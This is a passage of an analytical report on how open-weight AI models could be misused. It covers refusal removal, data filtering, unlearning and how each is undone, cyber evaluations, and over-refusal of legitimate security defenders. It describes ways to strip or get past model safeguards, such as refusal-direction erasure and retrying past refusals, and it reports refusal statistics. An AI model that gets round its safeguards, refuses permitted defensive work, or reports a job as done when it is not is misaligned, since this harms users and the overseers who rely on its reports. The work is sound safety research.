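Outsiders can verify that gpt-oss fell short of experts on protocols, but they cannot verify that this places it below High. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and pointed out that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, which tests protocol errors, and an earlier version of that test had overstated the models' scores until OpenAI corrected it. METR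 asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement and has internal thresholds set in advance, but it did not share them.

METR's review was useful but narrow. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. Of its six most urgent requests, METR considered five carried out and the sixth, on the criteria, partly addressed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account, and it considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. The assumptions about the attacker also excluded some plausible cases, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

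### What halving the biology data did

As a precaution, OpenAI used filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from the data for gpt-oss. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs similarly on general benchmarks and whose biology data had not been halved. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

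gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data had no visible effect. The authors add that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. Elsewhere, though, they concede that restoring the documents their filters removed could improve the model further.

The comparison supports only a limited conclusion because the two models differ in more than their biology data. Scientific text is also so repetitive that half of a large collection may still contain nearly every important fact. Restoring the duplicates would then add little, though restoring documents that the filters had removed might add a lot. Stronger filtering, which aims to leave no usable copy of the hazardous material, needs a separate test.

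### Nothing to unlock in the cyber tests

For cyber skill, the study relied mainly on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The team trained the cyber version on 264 such challenges and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. A model received credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

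The released gpt-oss never refused, so P(comply) in the equation from the first section was already 1, and any improvement had to come from greater accuracy. The further training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the error bars. According to OpenAI's model card, the cyber version scored three percentage points below o3.

Web access helped little. The cyber version made no attempt to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing produced information that advanced the task in only 4%. Many failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on cyber challenges changed little, because the model had already been trained extensively to use tools. They also tried training it on another model's successful solutions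 and letting it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method raised the score by more than four points.

An attacker could simply let the model try again. To estimate how far repetition would go, the authors fitted a curve to the results:

solved within k tries (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α allows for tries that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the tries are independent. If it is lower, each additional try adds less. According to the fitted curve, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 tries. Such estimates depend heavily on α. With a hypothetical p of 5%, reaching 75% takes about 27 tries if α is 1 and about 730 if α is 0.5. Hundreds of tries may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

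The harder test used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must plan an operation and link several steps together. Every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues imply some success when the team supplied a rough plan, whereas the model card reports none. Because every unaided score was zero, the test could not detect a small difference between the models. It does show that these models could not complete the operations unaided in August 2025, but later cyber evaluations cover much stronger models.

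The absence of refusals also reflects the challenges themselves, which are recognised exercises with no real victim. A model that attempts all of them may still refuse to attack a named company. The study shows that removing refusal did not improve gpt-oss's hacking skill, but it does not measure how many real attacks the released model would have refused to help with.

### How much the release added to existing open models

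OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that hostile training did not raise it to the High level and that, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released version. According to the model card, at least one unaltered rival scored close to even the hostile version on most tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add slightly to publicly available biological capability, without substantially advancing it.

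The comparison was unequal because gpt-oss received expensive extra training and a browser, while the three rival models received no extra training and, in OpenAI's own biology tests, no browser. To partly compensate, OpenAI included Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities.

This flaw mostly strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk. If a rival model already matches the trained gpt-oss without extra training, the same training would probably put it ahead. Where gpt-oss led, as on TroubleshootingBench, training the rivals too might have narrowed or erased the lead. But the flaw also weakens any reassurance about open models in general, because nobody in the study measured how dangerous Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking could become with the same training.

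Models with similar scores can also differ in practical ways. Qwen3 Thinking has 235 billion parameters, about twice as many as gpt-oss, and a larger model generally needs more hardware. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores leave out ease of use, ease of further training and how often a model invents facts. For a person with a single processor, gpt-oss might have been an improvement even if a larger model matched it on every test.

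An attacker can also use several models. One outside reviewer suggested measuring how far open models could fill the gaps left when closed models refuse. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its harmless test questions, except those in Gryphon, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That objection is reasonable for those tests, but the reviewer's scenario is realistic. A person could use the best closed model for everything it will answer and a refusal-removed model only for the rest. The altered model would then matter most for the requests that a harmless benchmark omits.

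The study tested only models, not people, although OpenAI defines High by what novices could do with a model's help. Low scores on protocol debugging make large uplift less likely, but they don't measure how well a novice would do with gpt-oss compared with a search engine or Kimi K2.

The result also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss somewhat better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, Qwen3 Thinking only 11 days before gpt-oss, and OpenAI relied on them when it concluded that the release would not significantly advance open models. Their release shrank the measured contribution of gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues share the concern, raised in the *International AI Safety Report*, that small additions from successive releases accumulate,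 and they recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### Open models since August 2025

Open models have since scored higher than o3, the study's upper reference point, on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table shows scores from Epoch's May 2026 data, with rounded uncertainty ranges.

| Model | Released | Weights | Index score | Range |
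|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | 147.3 | 144–154 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 142.2 | 139–148 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 | 142–153 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 | 135–148 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 | 143–152 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 | 145–155 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 | 148–159 |

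The scores are consistent with OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not lead the open models when it came out, although the ranges overlap. They also show small gains adding up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. The score rose by less than one point from Qwen3 Thinking to DeepSeek-V3.2, by about two more with Kimi K2.5, and by about three more with Kimi K2.6. Each increase is smaller than the uncertainty on a single score, but together they took open models from just below o3 to several points above it in nine months.

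Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and seven points. The lag varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model.

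These estimates come from standardised tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek R1, but cautions that such tests use simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Practical use also suggests that open models have improved considerably. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic its revenue, whereas nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work.

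The newer models make the marginal risk of gpt-oss even smaller, since a person looking for a capable open model now has better options. The 2025 argument that a model is below High because it is weaker than o3 no longer works for new releases that are stronger than o3. Epoch's index does not measure skill in biology, so a higher score does not prove that Kimi K2.6 would pass the protocol tests that gpt-oss failed. Finding out would require the same kind of experiment on Kimi K2.6, with its refusal removed and serious effort put into elicitation.

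## Models trained without hazardous biology texts

Removing refusal can only release what a model has already learned. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch in the same way, but removed documents on hazardous biology from the training data for some of them. This comparison is a better guide to what happens when a model never sees the material than the one for gpt-oss, where OpenAI halved some of the biology data without visibly weakening the model.

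Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, included many academic papers and worked instructions. The team trained the models only until the unfiltered one could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions, and used its remaining computing capacity for filtering experiments. All the models are therefore weaker than commercial models of similar size.

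### How the filters chose documents

Li and colleagues had released WMDP along with 24,453 biology papers that they classed as close to hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms from about 15,000 of these papers. A program then searched more than 400 million training documents and kept all those that contained fewer than two of the terms.

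The strong filter discarded every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, so each filter removed about 35 million of them. In the annealing stage, the weak filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that judged their content and let many through, so it removed only 5.0% of the annealing documents.

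In the team's tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous papers, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers accepted this because they preferred losing some ordinary biology to missing hazardous material. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filter was also well matched to the test, because its blocklist was based partly on the papers used to write the WMDP exam questions. A developer trying to remove real weapons knowledge has no such list of sources and may miss more.

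### Scores with and without the answer options

Because models can guess many WMDP answers from the options alone, the team added a cloze version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers give the model the question, measure the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjust for length and record the most probable answer. This works for 1,076 of the 1,273 questions. The others need the full list of options, for example because one option is "All of the above".

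Scores in the table are percentages. Random guessing would give 25% on each of the three biology tests. The "robust" column excludes questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | All biology questions | Robust multiple-choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 43 | 36 | 56 |
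| Weak filter | 41 | 34 | 27 | 58 |
| Strong filter | 40 | 35 | 24 | 56 |

On the cloze test, both filtered models scored within sampling error of guessing. General ability was mostly unchanged, although the strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam and one of the four general tests, by almost two points. The team also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to exam questions. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the robust score by about two points for both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one, so the gap between them remained.

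The multiple-choice result is less clear-cut than the cloze result. After the correction for guessing used earlier for Llama and Qwen, the unfiltered model scores about 24% on the robust questions and the filtered models score 12 to 14%, so filtering removed only about half of the measured knowledge. Some of the remaining score may reflect test-taking skill, such as ruling out implausible options. The cloze test probably underestimates knowledge, because a model can have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the examiner's wording of it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scores 72% on the full multiple-choice test but only 46% on the cloze version.

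### What removing refusal could unlock

The *Deep Ignorance* models had no refusal training, and the team did not turn them into chat assistants. The study therefore did not remove refusal. It measured only accuracy, the second factor in the first section's equation.

Suppose a developer had trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and someone then removed all refusal. Cloze scores, corrected for guessing, can serve as a rough estimate of each model's accuracy. On that estimate, the share of requests that get a useful answer would rise from 0.8% to 15% for the unfiltered model and from 0.1% to 2% for the weakly filtered one. Both shares increase twentyfold, but the weakly filtered model would still rarely give a useful answer. These figures have all the faults of an estimate based on exam questions, and even the unfiltered model is weak. The difference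 between filtered and unfiltered versions would matter more in a more knowledgeable model.

A model trained without texts on a subject can still write fluently about it while getting the facts wrong. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their most thorough method removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The resulting models' answers to common health questions scored ten to twenty times lower for correctness than those of an unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

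Filtering does not make a model less willing to answer harmful requests. The *Deep Ignorance* team also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from other researchers, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After further training on harmful examples, the two produced harmful answers at almost the same rate. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A developer who wants a model to lack weapons knowledge and decline requests for it still has to train it to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can make this easier. After the same refusal training, models that had never seen medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary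 requests.

Filtering also protects the public only to the extent that other freely available models lack the same knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as the *Deep Ignorance* models and scores ten points higher than the unfiltered one on the cloze test. Dombrowski and colleagues easily removed Llama's refusal.

### Teaching the model what it missed

Someone with the weights can try to put the knowledge back. To simulate this, the *Deep Ignorance* team trained its models on two passes through the 24,453 hazardous-proxy papers. The training took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more steps than the team found in any earlier attack of this kind with reported details. The papers also made this a demanding test, because they include the sources of the exam questions. Training on 80,000 of the documents that the classifier rated most hazardous restored less of the knowledge.

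The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI describes this as resistance rather than robustness and expects that enough good data would overcome it. Co-author Stephen Casper was less careful in a University of Oxford press release (2025), where he said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The study's curves show the models acquiring some of the missing knowledge.

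Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run costs about $50 in computing, and they describe this as enough to reverse the filtering. That is a stronger claim than *Deep Ignorance* makes, since its models had not fully caught up. But *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

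They expect data to be an attacker's main obstacle. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they think a good training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This is plausible for real weapons knowledge, which is harder to collect than a harmless proxy, but less convincing for the papers in the experiment, which came from a public database and which Li and colleagues had already sorted. One capable team could also do the work for everyone else, as with removing refusal.

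Filtering looks much less effective in a medical experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of the training data that was most medical for a model of about one billion parameters. The model then needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is roughly 16 papers of the average length in the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

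The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their style and common vocabulary, while WMDP questions require particular facts. Prediction is therefore probably easier to recover, though neither study tests this explanation. The models also differ in size and subject, so the token counts are not comparable.

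Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger treatment. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. This reduced its general ability only slightly. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as without the adjustments, but still only a few hundred papers' worth of text.

### Unlearning after training

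Filtering requires a developer to decide before training which material to exclude. Unlearning is applied to a finished model and costs far less, so it appeals to developers who have already paid for training, but it has been much easier to undo than filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes the unwanted subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test. After a small amount of training on the biology papers, the circuit-broken model again scored close to the unfiltered model.

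Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also restored much of the unlearned model's performance. Those articles could hardly have taught it specialised virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The filtered models gained nothing from the same articles. An unlearned model is like a parent model that refuses, because both still contain the knowledge and an alteration that takes little compute makes it available again.

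Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that steers the model's internal response to unwanted text towards random values. They counted the tokens of medical text that each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match an unfiltered one. The model trained without medical words needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, while the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of filtering over unlearning in this test therefore depended heavily on how thorough the filtering was. *Deep Ignorance* found a more than tenfold gap with document filtering, but it used a different unlearning method and scored answers to questions.

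### Giving the model the missing text

An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of hazardous-proxy papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract a question was based on.

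A filtered model with circuit breaking added failed to process hazardous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. But further training disables circuit breaking, and no tested combination of defenses withstood further training and text supplied in the prompt together.

The test assumes perfect retrieval, since the researchers always supplied the one abstract that contained the answer. A real user or their search tool would first have to find the right document, which might be wrong, incomplete or difficult to recognise. The model then helps the user read and combine sources they could already get. This may help a novice a lot with a technical paper, but multiple-choice questions about single abstracts don't measure it. If a model has search tools, filtering makes its user depend on what is available online, which narrows the gap between using the model and using a search engine.

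### Larger models and commercial developers

So far, filtering has been more effective in larger models, though they might need less help to fill the gaps it leaves. Rathi and Radford's largest model, trained without medical words, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents instead of single words gave a factor of about 30. Both factors were smaller in smaller models. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ethan Roland and others that found the same trend in language models of up to five billion parameters.

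Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses, or from a handful of examples found by search. It might also infer missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains, since removing all the related science would make the model useless for legitimate research.

Maiwald and colleagues have some evidence on this from protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of up to three billion parameters without viral proteins. When they trained the largest one further on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap with an unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with that training and stayed ahead, so the non-viral data replaced only part of what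 was missing. Retraining directly on the removed viral sequences restored nearly all of it for less than $80. These models do not reason in words, so the result is only suggestive for a chatbot, but it shows that permitted data can rebuild some of a filtered ability.

Commercial developers have disclosed little that would settle this question. Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models without documents that a classifier had flagged as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, while the models kept their useful abilities. If the figure refers to accuracy above chance, about two-thirds of the measured capability remained.

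*Deep Ignorance* notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data, but that none has said exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the effect. An outsider who finds that a large open model does badly on hazardous biology therefore cannot tell whether filtering is the reason. To find out, a developer would have to train a second copy without the filter, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did under a computing contract worth $476,000. That comparison would cost far more for the largest open models.

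## Cyber tasks that models already agree to attempt

Removing refusal can add little to a model that already attempts what people ask of it. The leading open-weight models attempt most of the hacking tasks in current tests, so their skill limits what a user can do with them. The clearest case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either of the two kinds of attack in the assessment, but it did much worse than the strongest closed models.

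### A simulated network and 41 browser flaws

One test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps that ends with stealing data. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The other test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with credit for intermediate stages such as reproducing a crash or gaining control over the program's memory. The top stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

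The table compares Kimi K3 with the most capable US models and with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | ExploitBench score | Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% | 0 |
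| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 76% | 20 |

Reaching step 17 means completing just over half of the steps, but probably less than that share of the work, because the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, against six and seven for the two best closed models. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The ExploitBench result is firmer, because if Kimi K3 could fully exploit more than about 7% of such flaws, it would probably have managed at least one of the 41.

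Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they are not, a model would need a 93% success rate per step to finish one attempt in ten, and 99% to finish seven in ten. The security company Irregular ran its own tests on a privately hosted copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as the first with open weights to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, though it solved none of the open-ended research tasks on real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap to closed models mostly to reliability over long operations, and less to basic security knowledge.

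UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route through it. This is still a serious capability, and the released model has it with its refusal training intact. A version with refusal removed would probably have scored about the same on these tests, but this is an inference from the released model's behaviour because the assessment did not include an altered version.

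Running Kimi K3 privately also requires far more hardware than running gpt-oss. According to Irregular, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

### How often models refuse to hack

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards also largely didn't impede AISI's tests of two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on tasks that involved reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI got past these refusals by retrying the task a few times.

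Even rare refusals could matter in a long attack if each one ended the run. A model that refused 2% of the time at each of 32 steps would avoid refusing in only 52% of runs, so removing refusal would nearly double the number of uninterrupted runs. But an attacker who can restart from the last step loses very little, and AISI's experience with DeepSeek suggests that restarting often works.

Refusal in chat is a poor guide to refusal in agentic tasks. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) found that the unmodified model refused all 28 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it refused only seven of the tasks and completed 18.

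Like the practice challenges given to gpt-oss, these tests have no real victims, so they cannot measure how much removing refusal would help against a real target. Removing refusal would help there mainly when people don't bother to disguise their purpose, or when an agent discovers that purpose partway through the task.

The institutes switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public versions keep them on. The difference between step 17 and step 28.5 therefore reflects capability and overstates how much more an ordinary attacker could get from the closed models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

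A closed model that could complete the simulated attack seven times in ten but refused 91.5% of the time would succeed in about 6% of attempts, fewer than Kimi K3's one in ten. The 6% is not a real system's success rate, because the figures behind it come from different models and different tests, and a persistent attacker could try more than once. But the calculation shows how a weaker model that always attempts the task can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually refuses. Removing refusal from a capable open model would matter most if developers began training open models to refuse as firmly as Astra does.

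### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate combines two kinds of test. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for technically minded beginners to suitable for experts with over ten years of experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, a test of the second kind, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it.

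DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones, a long attack, than the headline estimate suggests. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so it trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on this attack. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also notes that a stalled run may reflect poor planning as much as poor hacking. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

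The open models are cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, although repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds.

Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months, from Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range.

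Even if the lag stays constant, open models keep improving. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted route. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human or AI defenders responded, and that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An open model that matched Astra four to seven months after Astra's September release would arrive between January and April 2027. But AISI cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards.

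Moonshot has since tried to limit capability directly by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified these scores. If they are right, the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still did better than K3. Filtering training data is harder in this field than in specialised virology, because a model that writes and repairs software well already has many of the skills that hacking requires.

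### What changes besides refusal

The Kimi K3 assessment covers only a released model. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) altered three small Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They measured refusals on legitimate security work, the quality of that work, general ability and "spillover", meaning compliance with misuse requests outside the authorised work. The test had 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with 20 ordinary tasks and 10 misuse requests.

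Some versions had a direction erased from their internal activations while they ran, which resembles abliteration but leaves the weights unchanged. Others were trained further using small add-on sets of weights. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the three models.

| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Misuse requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
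| Parent | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 10% |
| Random direction erased | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 10% |
| One refusal direction erased | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions erased | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 10% |
| Trained on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 14% | 0.88 | 30% |
| Trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 13% |
| Trained not to refuse security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.80 | 13% |
| Trained not to refuse, plus general tasks | 0.84 | 0% | 0.86 | 27% |

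Erasing one refusal direction barely improved the security work. It reduced refusals on those tasks no more than erasing a random direction did, so the few refusals that disappeared may have had nothing to do with the refusal direction. Compliance with misuse requests, however, rose from 10% to 47%. The scorer counted a reply as compliant if it didn't refuse and contained procedural language, without checking whether the procedure would work. The altered models were therefore much more willing to help with misuse, but there was no sign that they had become more capable.

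The model with four directions erased still declines nine in ten misuse requests, so it provides little evidence about the effects of removing refusal. It otherwise looks like a better tradeoff, with a similar security score and no increase in spillover.

Training raised the security score far more, and most of that gain cannot have come from ending refusals. The parent models refused 17% of the security tasks. Perfect answers to all of those would have raised the average by at most 0.17, from 0.46 to 0.63. The trained versions scored 0.87, so at least 0.24 of the 0.41 gain came from better answers to tasks that the parents had already attempted. The version trained on security tasks and the one trained not to refuse them scored the same, which also suggests that the gain came from practice on the subject.

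The size of that gain is doubtful. Isaac and Gervais scored most answers by automatic rules. They also used 240 generated security examples for training, which may have taught the models the expected form of an answer as well as its substance. When they ran the repaired code for four tasks, the parent model passed one and the trained versions passed two.

The results for erasure are also unstable. In a pilot with 26 prompts, erasing one direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12. In the larger test, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.39 to 0.54. Because the effect reversed when the prompts changed, it is weak evidence of either damage or benefit. The rise in misuse compliance is better supported, because it appeared in both tests and again when the researchers repeated the experiment on one model with different random seeds. Models this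 small may not behave like Kimi K3, but the results are a reason not to treat a fall in refusals as a gain in skill.

### When refusals block defenders

Defenders of computer systems use much the same vocabulary as attackers, so refusal can also stop legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from defenders in a US competition where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, the only open-weight model of the three, 6.6%.

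The models refused important tasks most often. They declined 43.8% of requests to harden a system's settings against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the requests were not matched one to one, so some of the difference may come from what the students were asking for.

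The models refused 21.8% of defenders' requests that mentioned authorisation, but only 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the first group to leave out the claim of authorisation, refusals fell to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of vocabulary, because the underlying tasks stayed the same. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, where attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

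These refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, and they included vague or deflecting answers. In a check of 200 responses, 50% matched the phrases, but human readers judged only 35% to be refusals. The overall rate can't be scaled down by the same proportion, because refusals were about four times as common in that sample as in the full set. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may differ in what they refuse.

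Removing refusal could give defenders useful answers to some of these refused requests, if the model knows the subject. Campbell and colleagues measured only whether the models answered, so the size of the benefit is unknown. For Llama, at most 6.6% of requests could benefit. The two models that refused more often are closed, so their users cannot alter them. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an automated defensive agent may be unable to, and could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done.

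Campbell and colleagues argue that refusal therefore favours attackers, who can choose an unrestricted model, while defenders at a company have to use an approved one. That disadvantage shrinks if the company allows open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Isaac and Gervais found that erasing the refusal direction hardly improved models' security work and made them much more willing to help with misuse. Their results favour training on security work instead for defenders who want to adapt an open-weight model.

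## Terrorism requests compared with a web search

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark is an attempt to compare a model's answers with what the same person could have found by searching the web, which none of the tests described so far did. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, announced the results of a pilot in July. A larger second edition of the benchmark followed in October.

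Adam Hadley founded and runs the organisation, and he has provided most of the public explanation of the results. The organisation also wants governments and developers to fund benchmarks of this kind. That interest is a reason to want an outside group to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

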